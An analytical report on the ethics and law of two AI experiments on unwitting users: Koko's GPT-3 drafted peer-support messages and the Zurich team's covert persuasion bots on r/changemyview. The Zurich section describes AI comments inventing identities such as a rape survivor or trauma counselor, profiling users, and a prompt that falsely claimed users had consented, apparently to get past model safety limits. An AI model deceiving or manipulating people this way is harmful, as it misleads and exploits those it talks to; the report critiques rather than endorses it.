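# AI experiments on unwitting users: the Koko chatbot and the Zurich Reddit persuasion study

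## Informed consent, ethics review and whom the rules cover

In October 2022 Koko, an online peer support service, let its volunteers send replies drafted by GPT-3, a large language model. Co-founder Rob Morris disclosed this in January 2023. From November 2024 to March 2025 a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to change it, and measured how often the comments changed minds. Critics of both experiments said that the people who read these texts had never agreed to be studied. Whether the law required the experimenters to get consent depends mostly on who paid for the work and what its purpose was.

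### Consent, deception and debriefing

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves and its risks. In the United States, the main text is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), usually called the Common Rule (45 CFR 46). It requires researchers to tell people beforehand that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen to them and which risks are foreseeable. Researchers must also tell them that they can refuse, or leave later, without penalty.

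Telling participants everything about an experiment can ruin it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, two researchers at Irish universities, who say that people respond differently to a news item when they know it may be misleading. To avoid this, researchers can use a cover story. They tell participants that the study is about news consumption in general, get their agreement to that, and reveal the real purpose at the end. These participants still know that they are in a study, whereas people in a covert field experiment do not.

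Academic fields disagree about how much deception is acceptable. According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016), psychologists allow deception if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn of it. Economists generally forbid it, mainly because people who expect to be deceived will behave differently in other researchers' experiments too.

Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did and why, often with a chance to withdraw their data. Even if they can withdraw their data, it is too late for them to decide whether to take part.

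A waiver of consent is an ethics committee's permission to run a study without prior consent, under set conditions. The general waiver in the Common Rule has five, and the committee has to find and document that the study meets all of them:

1. The study carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
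3. If the study uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably do it with unidentifiable ones.
4. Going without consent will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Participants get further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A covert test of persuasion would probably meet the second condition, because warning participants would change the effect being measured. Whether it would meet the first and fourth is much more debatable. Researchers cannot grant themselves a waiver, even if they are sure the study meets every condition.

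### What an ethics committee does

An ethics committee reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States, this is the institutional review board (IRB). Under the Common Rule, an IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Before approving a study, it must find that the design keeps risks down, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that the researchers will seek consent unless a waiver applies. It also considers privacy and extra safeguards for people vulnerable to pressure.

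The Code of Federal Regulations directs review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. So a board may consider the value of knowing how persuasive an LLM is, but it should not count as a risk the chance that somebody later uses the findings to manipulate voters.

Approval covers only the study that the board reviewed. Researchers must report any proposed change and wait for approval before making it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change alone. The board can suspend a study that departs from the board's requirements. University officials may block an approved study but may not let one go ahead without the board's approval.

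### The reach of the Common Rule

These requirements bind a researcher only if the Common Rule covers the work, which depends first on how the rule defines research and human subjects. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A service programme can contain research, so an activity that offers people help can still be research. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, and interaction includes simply communicating with them.

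Anonymous data place a study outside the rules only in some cases. If a researcher never deals with the person and holds nothing that can identify them, there is usually no human subject. Surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour are exempt if nobody can readily work out from the records who the people were. Reuse of existing private information is exempt on a similar basis, provided that the researcher neither contacts nor re-identifies anyone. But a person whom a researcher has manipulated or talked to is a human subject even if no name is attached to the data. The exemption for harmless, brief behavioural interventions on adults requires their agreement in advance, including agreement to being misled if the study deceives them about its nature or purpose. No exemption covers a secret intervention merely because the data are anonymous.

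The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and institutions with federal support for such research give a written assurance that they will comply. An institution can also choose to hold all its research to the same standard, whoever funds it, and a journal can make compliance a condition of publication.

A private company testing its product with its own money is normally outside the rule for that reason alone. The test may also fall outside because it does not seek generalizable knowledge. A firm that shows half its users a new layout, for example, may only want to decide whether to keep it. That argument is weaker if the firm designed the test to answer a scientific question, and looks weaker still if it publishes the answer in a scientific journal. The funding argument applies either way. Strictly speaking, "exempt" research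 is research that the rule would otherwise cover, whereas a privately funded product test is usually not covered in the first place. This distinction matters for Morris's claim that Koko's test was exempt. State and local laws can still apply to both exempt research and privately funded tests.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known example of how these rules work in practice for a company is an experiment that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 users. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was a doctoral student there at the time of the experiment.

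The Facebook experiment changed which of their friends' posts people saw in the News Feed. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook then withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID. Facebook withheld a comparable share of posts at random from control groups. All posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

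Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what users wrote themselves. When the feed had fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it had fewer negative posts, the pattern reversed. The largest effects were tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. This is some evidence that the average user came to little harm, but not much evidence about users who were already depressed. In any case, an ethics committee has to judge the risk before anyone knows the result.

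According to the paper, every user accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy on joining, "constituting informed consent for this research". This falls far short of the Common Rule's standard, because accepting a general policy when opening an account doesn't tell users that a particular study is under way, what its purpose is, or how to avoid taking part. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists the lack of informed consent and the lack of meaningful third-party ethical review as the two main complaints in the outcry that followed.

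Cornell's IRB never reviewed the Facebook experiment as research on people. It concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research", because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only results and no user data. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compared that statement with the paper's list of contributions, in which all three authors "designed research". It also reproduced emails from Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Fiske had relied on her understanding from the authors that Cornell's board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset".

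Cornell had a reasonable argument for not reviewing the study. The definition of a human subject depends on whether a researcher obtains information about a person, and according to the paper, Kramer alone performed the experiment and analysed the data. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, a scholar of research ethics, agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review it. But if academics can help design an intervention, leave the company to carry it out and then write up the results, the work does not get the review it would have had if they had carried it out themselves, which is a serious gap even if nobody planned it.

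PNAS responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), a notice by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. He wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so when collecting the data, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using them. He still called it "a matter of concern" that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The paper stayed published. Retraction Watch, which tracks corrections and retractions in science, called the notice "a bit difficult to parse".

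Hancock said in his defence that consent "can be waived when the intervention, the test, is minimally risky", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Professor Involved in Facebook Study Affecting 700,000 Unknowing Users* (2014). Minimal risk is the first of five conditions for a waiver, but a board has to find that they are met, and in this case no board did.

### The Swiss Human Research Act

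Swiss law covers research according to its subject matter, so it treats private sponsors and public universities alike. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Research involving Human Beings* (2011), or Human Research Act, applies to research "concerning human diseases and concerning the structure and function of the human body". Diseases include impairments of mental health. Research on structure and function covers anatomy, physiology and genetics, as well as interventions and their effects on the body. The constitution has a similar limit, as the Swiss Confederation's *FCSC Art. 118b* (2024) requires informed consent in connection with biological and medical research.

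Within its scope, the Act lets researchers give incomplete information about individual aspects of a project only in exceptional cases, where the method makes it essential and the risks and burdens are minimal. They must then inform participants as soon as possible, and may use data only from those who consent. This consent requirement goes further than the American waiver, under which people learn about the study afterwards where appropriate but have no guaranteed right to withhold their data.

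A study of whether comments change people's opinions online seems to fall outside the Act, because it investigates neither a disease nor the body. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) says that studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside the Act, and that a study's aim is decisive while its method is usually irrelevant. The university's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences (the faculty ethics committee), likewise says that research collecting only behavioural data falls outside as a rule. It also says that the exact boundary is still unclear, and advises applicants to consult the cantonal ethics committee, which enforces the Act's review requirement,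 in doubtful cases. There seems to be little doubt about an ordinary persuasion study.

The remaining rules are the university's own, which are much less strict. The 2018 policy lists experimental set-ups that can harm participants, including studies that deliberately deceive and studies of people who don't know they are subjects. The law doesn't require a review even for these, though a funder or publisher may insist on one or the project leader may want one. Under the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the faculty ethics committee's rules of procedure, the committee examines a project when its leader applies and gives an advisory opinion, which can be positive, negative, or positive on conditions. If the plan changes in an ethically doubtful way, the leader "should" file an amendment, whereas an American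 board's approval doesn't cover a change until the board has cleared it.

The University of Lucerne has similar rules to Zurich's. Its Ethics Board reviews social science projects outside the cantonal committees' jurisdiction, explicitly including research in social networks, and researchers "may" request a review for most of these projects.

The Zurich guide's substantive requirements are demanding. Participants must consent before a study begins, either in writing or, online, by clicking on a declaration. Continuing with the study does not count as consent. Researchers who deceive participants must explain the deception as soon as data collection ends. If they collect data covertly, they also need each participant's express written consent to use it. This version of the guide dates from September 2025, some months after the Reddit experiment, so it does not prove what the committee expected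 at the time.

### Reading posts and joining the conversation

Unlike these two experiments, much online research involves no contact with anyone, such as when a researcher collects old forum posts. The Common Rule places few limits on this kind of observation, since a post that anyone can read is hardly private information, and observation of public behaviour is exempt under the conditions above. People can still object. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British-based team that gathered posts from r/schizophrenia, anonymised them and published an analysis in 2024. The researchers said they had ethical approval, but they had not asked the forum's moderators, although the forum's rules required it. They retracted the paper after complaints. The moderators then polled the forum's users, who chose to keep the rule.

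The complaint there was about privacy and about ignoring a community's stated wishes. The researchers had not changed what anyone on the forum read or thought. A researcher who posts something to see how people react changes their situation for the sake of the study, so consent then concerns what happens to them as well as to their words. Facebook's experiment also changed people's situation, because Facebook chose which posts they would not see, even though it wrote none of them.

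Krafft and colleagues considered the problem of consent in experiments with bots that pass as ordinary users, like the actors psychologists plant among their participants. Asking for consent is awkward because anyone might read a public comment, and a private message asking permission might intrude more than the experiment would. They concluded that many such studies are possible only with a waiver of consent, which limits them to minimal risk. They also thought that what the bot says matters. Upvoting posts at random is slightly deceptive about the bot's tastes, but a bot that reports feelings, or events from a life it has not had, is lying.

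They suggested debriefing users with a notice on the bot's profile when the experiment ends, though a reader who saw one comment and moved on would be unlikely to find it. They also advised researchers to obey a site's terms of service unless the research question is impossible to answer otherwise and the benefits outweigh the harm, and to get the ethics committee's approval before breaching the terms.

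## Koko: GPT-3 drafts in a peer support service

Koko is a free service where struggling people get short supportive messages from other users. It grew out of Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab, according to Closegap, which works with schools and has partnered with Koko. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that by January 2023 Koko claimed over 2 million users, most of them adolescents.

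### One message, step by step

On the chat platform Discord, a person who wanted help sent a direct message to a chatbot called Koko Bot, answered a few multiple-choice questions and described their problem in a few sentences. Koko passed the text anonymously to another user, who could reply with a short message, according to Edwards in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*.

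While people waited, Koko asked them to help somebody else, so the volunteers were largely the same people as the recipients. Vice's reporters, who tried the service for *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), could pick one of four ready-made openings, such as "I've been there", and add some sentences of their own. The volunteers were therefore used to getting some help from the bot with their wording.

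In October 2022, Koko began offering volunteers reply drafts written by GPT-3. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, volunteers could edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it. The headline is wrong about the system, since ChatGPT didn't come out until November. In a demonstration video, Morris showed GPT-3 answering a short post within seconds. According to Koko, the recipient saw the reply with the label "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Recipients could rate replies. Koko withdrew the feature after a few days.

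### The results Morris announced

Morris disclosed the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023, in a thread that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". Koko had used GPT-3 on about 30,000 messages, with humans supervising "as needed". Co-drafted messages got significantly higher ratings than messages that people wrote alone (p < .001), and response times fell by half, "to well under a minute". Koko had still withdrawn the feature. Morris wrote that it "didn't work" after people learned that a machine had helped to write the messages, because simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". Morris argued that a machine has no experience of hardship and takes no time out of its day to respond, and compared its sympathy to an e-card rather than a card that somebody went out to buy.

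Koko never published a paper on the test, so outsiders can't check these results. The p-value shows only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference in ratings this large, and with this many messages even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. If Koko compared 30,000 co-drafted messages with as many human ones and treated every rating as independent, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations would have been enough to reach that p-value. That is about as small as the effects in Facebook's emotional contagion study. The ratings were probably not independent. If the 4,000 people were the recipients, they got an average of seven or eight co-drafted messages each, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

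How messages came to be co-drafted matters even more. If volunteers chose when to take a draft, they may have taken one mostly for easy posts, or the volunteers who liked the feature may already have been better at helping. Random assignment would have dealt with both problems, but Morris did not say whether Koko used it. He also did not say what share of recipients gave ratings, or whether anyone felt better a day later.

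The response times are ambiguous too. If they measure how long a volunteer spent on a reply, then volunteers read the post, read the draft and decided what to change in well under a minute. This is good for someone waiting for an answer, but it leaves little time for supervision.

### Whether recipients knew

The thread reads like an admission of concealment, because saying that people "learned" of the machine's part implies that they had not known of it earlier. Edwards took it that way and reported that Koko had not informed people first. Morris replied that this was a misreading. He told Vice that users knew from the start because Koko introduced them to the bot when they joined and labelled the messages, and that recipients could decide whether to read the label. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), a statement signed by Morris, also said that recipients saw the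 bot's involvement every time a volunteer used GPT-3.

Morris told Gizmodo that by the people who "learned" he had meant himself and his team, who found the messages formulaic once they had read enough of them. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reported instead that Koko's leaders found that users could often tell when a bot had written a reply, and disliked those replies once they knew. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the labels worked, users would already have known which replies involved a bot. Morris's account fits the ratings better, since the labelled messages scored higher, but it also means that the thread's most quoted finding was the impression of a few staff members.

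Koko probably did label the messages. Morris gave several outlets nearly the same wording within days, and neither Vice nor Gizmodo reported finding an unlabelled one. But the label was a poor disclosure. Koko Bot was also the name of the bot that ran the service and supplied questions and ready-made openings, so recipients could easily take "in collaboration with Koko Bot" to mean the usual prompts, and would be unlikely to guess that a language model might have written every word. The label also conflicted with Koko's promise on Discord of "real people who truly get you".

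Volunteers saw the draft and chose whether to use it. This seems to be what Morris meant when he called the feature "opt-in", in a clarification quoted in Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. Recipients could not choose whether to receive an AI-drafted message, since it was already in front of them by the time they saw a label. Some of them would have known about the feature from volunteering themselves, but the number is unknown.

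"Unwitting" fits the recipients' part in a test, but it is too strong if it means that Koko hid the AI from them. Morris never claimed that Koko told recipients it was comparing two kinds of reply, or that they could ask for human replies only. The volunteers, whose response times Koko was measuring, may have been just as uninformed about the comparison.

### Morris's case for going without consent or review

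Morris told Vice that everyone consents when using the service, and that a university study of this kind would count as "exempt". He argued that the test added no risk and involved no deception, and that Koko collected no names, phone numbers or other identifying details. He also had no plans to publish the results.

Morris was probably right that federal law did not require consent, but mainly for a reason he didn't give. The Common Rule does not cover private work without federal support. Edwards first reported the opposite and had to correct it. The reasons Morris gave would not have helped a university study much. Anonymous data would not have made the test exempt, because Koko had changed what people received. Most of its users were adolescents, and the exemption for brief, harmless interventions does not cover them. Although Morris did not publish a paper, his thread drew general lessons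 about machines and empathy.

His claim of no added risk is the most doubtful. Koko's ordinary helpers were untrained strangers, so the alternative to GPT-3 was hardly safe, and a human saw each draft before it went out. But nobody had tested GPT-3 for this use. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking support are vulnerable and that anyone going beyond standard care should "overly disclose" it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked Vice who is accountable when the AI suggests something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving that to the volunteers who picked the drafts. Her objection is serious if the volunteer is the main safeguard, as Morris implied, and is also a teenager who came for help.

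The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected on behalf of both the field and the users. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, he said that anyone who wants to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way" and offend as many practitioners and potential users as possible. Morris accepted part of the criticism, telling Gizmodo that whether such work outside academia should go through an IRB was "an important question". Koko announced that its clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval for future work.

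### Koko's trial of crisis resources

Koko had taken part in academic research before. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports an earlier test on Koko users of an automated tool meant to get more people in crisis to use crisis services. Two of the three authors worked at Harvard.

Koko ran another randomised trial in August and September 2022, weeks before the GPT-3 test. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Software on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord identified users aged 18 to 25 whose posts contained words suggesting a risk of self-harm, and directed them to Koko. People whose answers confirmed the risk got either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise that helped them write a safety plan and gave hotline details.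 Among 374 participants, those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to report using the resources.

Participants consented only by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service. Stony Brook University's IRB classed the university's part as "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, the Stony Brook psychologist among the authors, explained that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, and that her lab had only analysed records without names. Cornell's board had used the same argument about Facebook, but it is more convincing here because the academics on the Facebook paper had helped design the experiment. Even so, a randomised trial on people at risk of suicide went ahead without any board judging whether its design was safe for them.

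Morris defended the lack of a separate consent step by arguing that such a step would drive people away before they reached any help. This is a reasonable argument for a waiver, and a board could have weighed it against the risks. Caplan called the trial "horribly unethical". To support his claim that the GPT-3 test was exempt, Morris had also told Vice that earlier, more complex Koko research had been exempt. If he had this trial in mind, the precedent was weak, because Stony Brook's decision covered only what its own staff did with the data.

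### The TalkLife trial

A university team had already tested nearly the same idea more carefully. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, another peer support platform, between April and September 2021. The volunteers saw a consent form on the first page, then each replied to ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site built to look like the platform's chat. A randomly chosen 139 could ask an AI system to suggest sentences to insert or replace, and the other 161 wrote unaided.

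Other TalkLife users, who had not written the original posts, found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unaided one 37%, with the rest tied. On an automated measure of empathy from 0 to 6, AI-assisted replies averaged 1.77 and unaided ones 1.48. Volunteers who said they found it hard to write replies gained the most.

Sharma and colleagues had removed posts about suicide and self-harm beforehand, and gave participants a button to flag anything unsafe. Six flagged cases needed closer review. In one, a post got past the filter because its writer had put spaces between the letters of a word about self-harm. In another, the AI's own suggestion contained a self-harm term. These numbers are small, but the system filtered both posts and suggestions, and no one in distress was waiting for the reply.

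The University of Washington's IRB determined that the trial was exempt, so Morris was right that research of this general kind can be. But in that case a board made the decision, and the people taking part had agreed to do so. (The authors of the old posts are another matter: the researchers got the posts with the platform's consent.)

In the safer design, the people who had written the posts never saw the replies, so the trial could not show how a reply feels to its intended recipient. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that asking support seekers for ratings carries ethical risks of its own. Koko's test did measure recipients' reactions, which was its one scientific advantage, but later researchers measured these with consent.

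### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

Morris's thread suggests a dilemma for anyone who wants to run such a test honestly. If people like AI-written sympathy only until they learn that an AI wrote it, asking for their consent would eliminate the effect being studied. Later experiments suggest that disclosure weakens the effect somewhat but falls far short of eliminating it.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose repeatedly between a human and an AI reply, always truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The difference was nearly a point on a seven-point scale in the first two studies and about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from a set selected for quality. Participants also thought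 more effort had gone into the AI's replies, which fits poorly with Morris's comparison with e-cards. In a fourth study, people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them. All participants had consented, and an IRB had approved the methods.

Wenger's participants rated replies from a source they had picked, so their ratings may overstate how well the AI would do with Koko's users, who had come for support from people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned each a partner and told them which kind it was. After a five-minute chat, only those who had wanted an AI clearly preferred it. Those who had wanted a human and got an AI rated its empathy about the same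 as other participants rated a human partner's, and were somewhat more satisfied. These results are modest, but much better than "it didn't work" would suggest.

Studies that vary the label mostly find that people rate messages slightly lower when told that AI wrote them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, telling people that AI had written a medical message lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, compared with telling them that a human had. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), labels made no difference to how people rated relationship advice, but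 31% of participants failed a recall check, so the labels may have been too easy to miss. The same could be true of a line on a Koko message that recipients "could decide to read or not".

Koko's messages also mixed human and AI writing, which most of these experiments did not test. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* used a label much like Koko's, saying that AI had helped to write parts of a message, and found that readers took such messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This may be closer to what bothered Morris. A kind note from a stranger is valuable partly because the stranger made the effort to write it, and a rating of the words might miss that. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) also gives some support to his complaint about formulaic prose.

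The later research weakens the claim that asking users first would have made the test pointless. It doesn't settle how distressed teenagers reacted to GPT-3 in 2022, because its participants were mostly adults who had signed up for a study, and the models were newer.

Shi and colleagues also found that after a single chat, 70% of people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for future emotional sharing, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared even among people who had first wanted a human. Morris had wondered in his thread whether people would come to seek support from machines instead of friends and family. Recipients might well want to know about that possibility before taking part, which is a reason to ask them first.

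### What would bind such a test in 2026

Federal agencies have mostly focused on chatbots that talk to users directly, rather than on tools that draft messages a volunteer may edit and send. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries into how seven chatbot companies monitor harm to children and teenagers, and the Food and Drug Administration called a meeting of advisers on AI mental health devices for that November, according to Fortune (2025).

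State laws on AI in mental health have a similar gap. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, but it exempts peer support, meaning help from people with experience of mental health conditions. Koko has always told users that its helpers are not therapists, so its volunteers would probably fall under the exemption. It is less clear whether a message counts as peer support when a volunteer forwards GPT-3's draft unread. Utah's 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but it is aimed at software that converses with users as a therapist would.

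A state research law could also cover privately funded experiments. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds the work. A company subject to that law would have to get a review board's approval, show that its test fits an exemption, or argue that it was only improving its product, not doing research.

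## The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview: method and results

The users of r/changemyview had no indication that LLMs had written some of the comments arguing with them, whereas Koko's volunteers knew that a machine had written their drafts, and the recipients saw at least a vague label.

The forum has almost 4 million members. Every direct reply to the original poster, the user who stated the view, must challenge some part of it, though replies further down the thread may agree with it. A user whose view changes, even slightly, gives a delta to the comment responsible. In the thread that the Zurich team used as its example, about paying teachers of shortage subjects more, one user gave a delta for help in considering "factors that I previously ignored". A delta is therefore a public concession on some point, but it doesn't show that the person gave up the view or still felt persuaded a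 week later.

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract that the team wrote while the experiment was still running. It reports that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The team later decided not to publish its results, so there is no full paper.

### From a post to an AI-written reply

The team's software handled each new post in six steps:

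1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, rejected posts that needed knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest date at which one of the models' knowledge ended.
2. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions (generic, personalized or community aligned), balancing them by topic and readability.
3. In the personalized condition only, another LLM read the original poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
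4. LLMs drafted 16 candidate replies. In the generic condition they saw only the post, and in the personalized condition they also saw the guessed attributes. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community aligned drafts all came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on old comments that had earned deltas.
5. An LLM judge ran a knockout tournament among the 16 drafts.
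6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of 10 to 180 minutes, usually near the short end.

A member of the team also reviewed every comment, to keep out anything harmful or unethical.

The team launched 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else and leaving 13. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team put its output at 10 to 15 posts a day and called this negligible compared with the forum's 7,000 posts a day. The team's figure must be for all 13 accounts together, since 15 posts a day over four months comes to about 1,800.

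The team also reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and took this as a sign of how well AI botnets could blend in. This is weak evidence, because Reddit's automated filters had caught most of the accounts and users may have had suspicions they didn't voice. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations.

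### Invented identities

In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, according to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted an account that wrote "I work at a domestic violence shelter" to support a point about men and women. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that an account in a thread on banning paid surrogacy said it had been a surrogate mother.

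The team's planned prompts allowed this. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quoted one that forbade lying about facts and real events but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona" and share past experiences. The distinction between facts and invented experiences hardly works on a forum like this one. If someone argues that surrogacy is fine because they have done it, their experience is the evidence. Another line in the prompts falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, interpreted this false statement as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

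The human reviewers evidently did not consider a made-up life story harmful. They also let through a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to classify the 1,532 comments in a public archive of the accounts' output. They found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% and an appeal to personal experience in 64.7%. The identity category is broad, covering someone's job or nationality as well as having survived a crime. Still, earlier studies had found that most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. The Decoder took the invented identities to be part of the personalized condition, but if each condition produced about a third of the comments, that condition alone can't account for the 42.9%. The archive doesn't link comments to conditions,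 so nobody outside the team can check whether the invented identities earned more deltas.

### Persuasive rates

The reported rates cover 478 posts. The last column shows what the rates would be if the team had kept the posts it dropped and none had produced a delta.

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Rate with dropped posts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 8.1% |
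| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 7.6% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 4.1% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | unknown |

Profiling the original posters was the most intrusive part of the design, and the moderators said that the team had added it without consulting the ethics committee. It brought no detectable gain. If the three groups were about equal in size, personalized replies received roughly 29 deltas and generic ones 27. The experiment was too small to show whether profiling helps, since the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 9-point gain. According to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, two large studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025 found that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information rather than by tailoring its arguments.

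The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. The human baseline counts only direct replies to the original poster and credits each reply with any delta in the thread below it, which favors the humans. The team also found that its results held after accounting for how quickly the AI replied. But another difference favors the AI: each of its comments was chosen from 16 candidates, while the baseline averages over everyone who replied.

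The AI could also make up whatever life story suited the argument. Willison pointed out that the result might only show that debaters who are free to fabricate, human or AI, do better than those who stick to the truth. Some human commenters surely lie too, but probably not in anything like 40% of comments. The team could have tested Willison's explanation with a condition that banned personas, but did not include one.

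Alpert and Adams complained that the team did not control for bots or trolls, and that its LLMs may have been persuading other LLMs. This is possible, but bots among the original posters would also have affected human commenters' rates. They also complained that the team did not control for deleted posts. The team had removed those posts from its analysis, but the complaint does point to a bigger problem.

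### The deleted posts

The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded the 55% that were later deleted, which left 478. It therefore excluded posts because of something that happened after the AI had replied. There is a reasonable case for this, because a person who deletes a post has probably stopped reading the replies and is unlikely to give anyone a delta. But the same applies when the reply comes from a human, and the team did not say whether it had also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

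If the human baseline also excluded deleted posts, the comparison is fair in this respect, and the AI replies earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. If it included them, the reported figures are too favourable to the AI. In the worst case, where no deleted post produced a delta, the AI rates fall to 45% of those reported. The personalized and generic replies would still earn deltas at about three times the human rate, but the community aligned replies, at 4.1%, would no longer be clearly better than the human ones.

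The claim that the AI beat nearly all individual users would be weakened more. The team compared the AI's rates with those of users who had made at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile among these users and in the 98th among "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Community aligned replies, at 9.0%, ranked only in the 88th and 75th percentiles, respectively. In the worst case, all three conditions fall below 9.0%, so even the personalized replies would rank below about a quarter of the experts.

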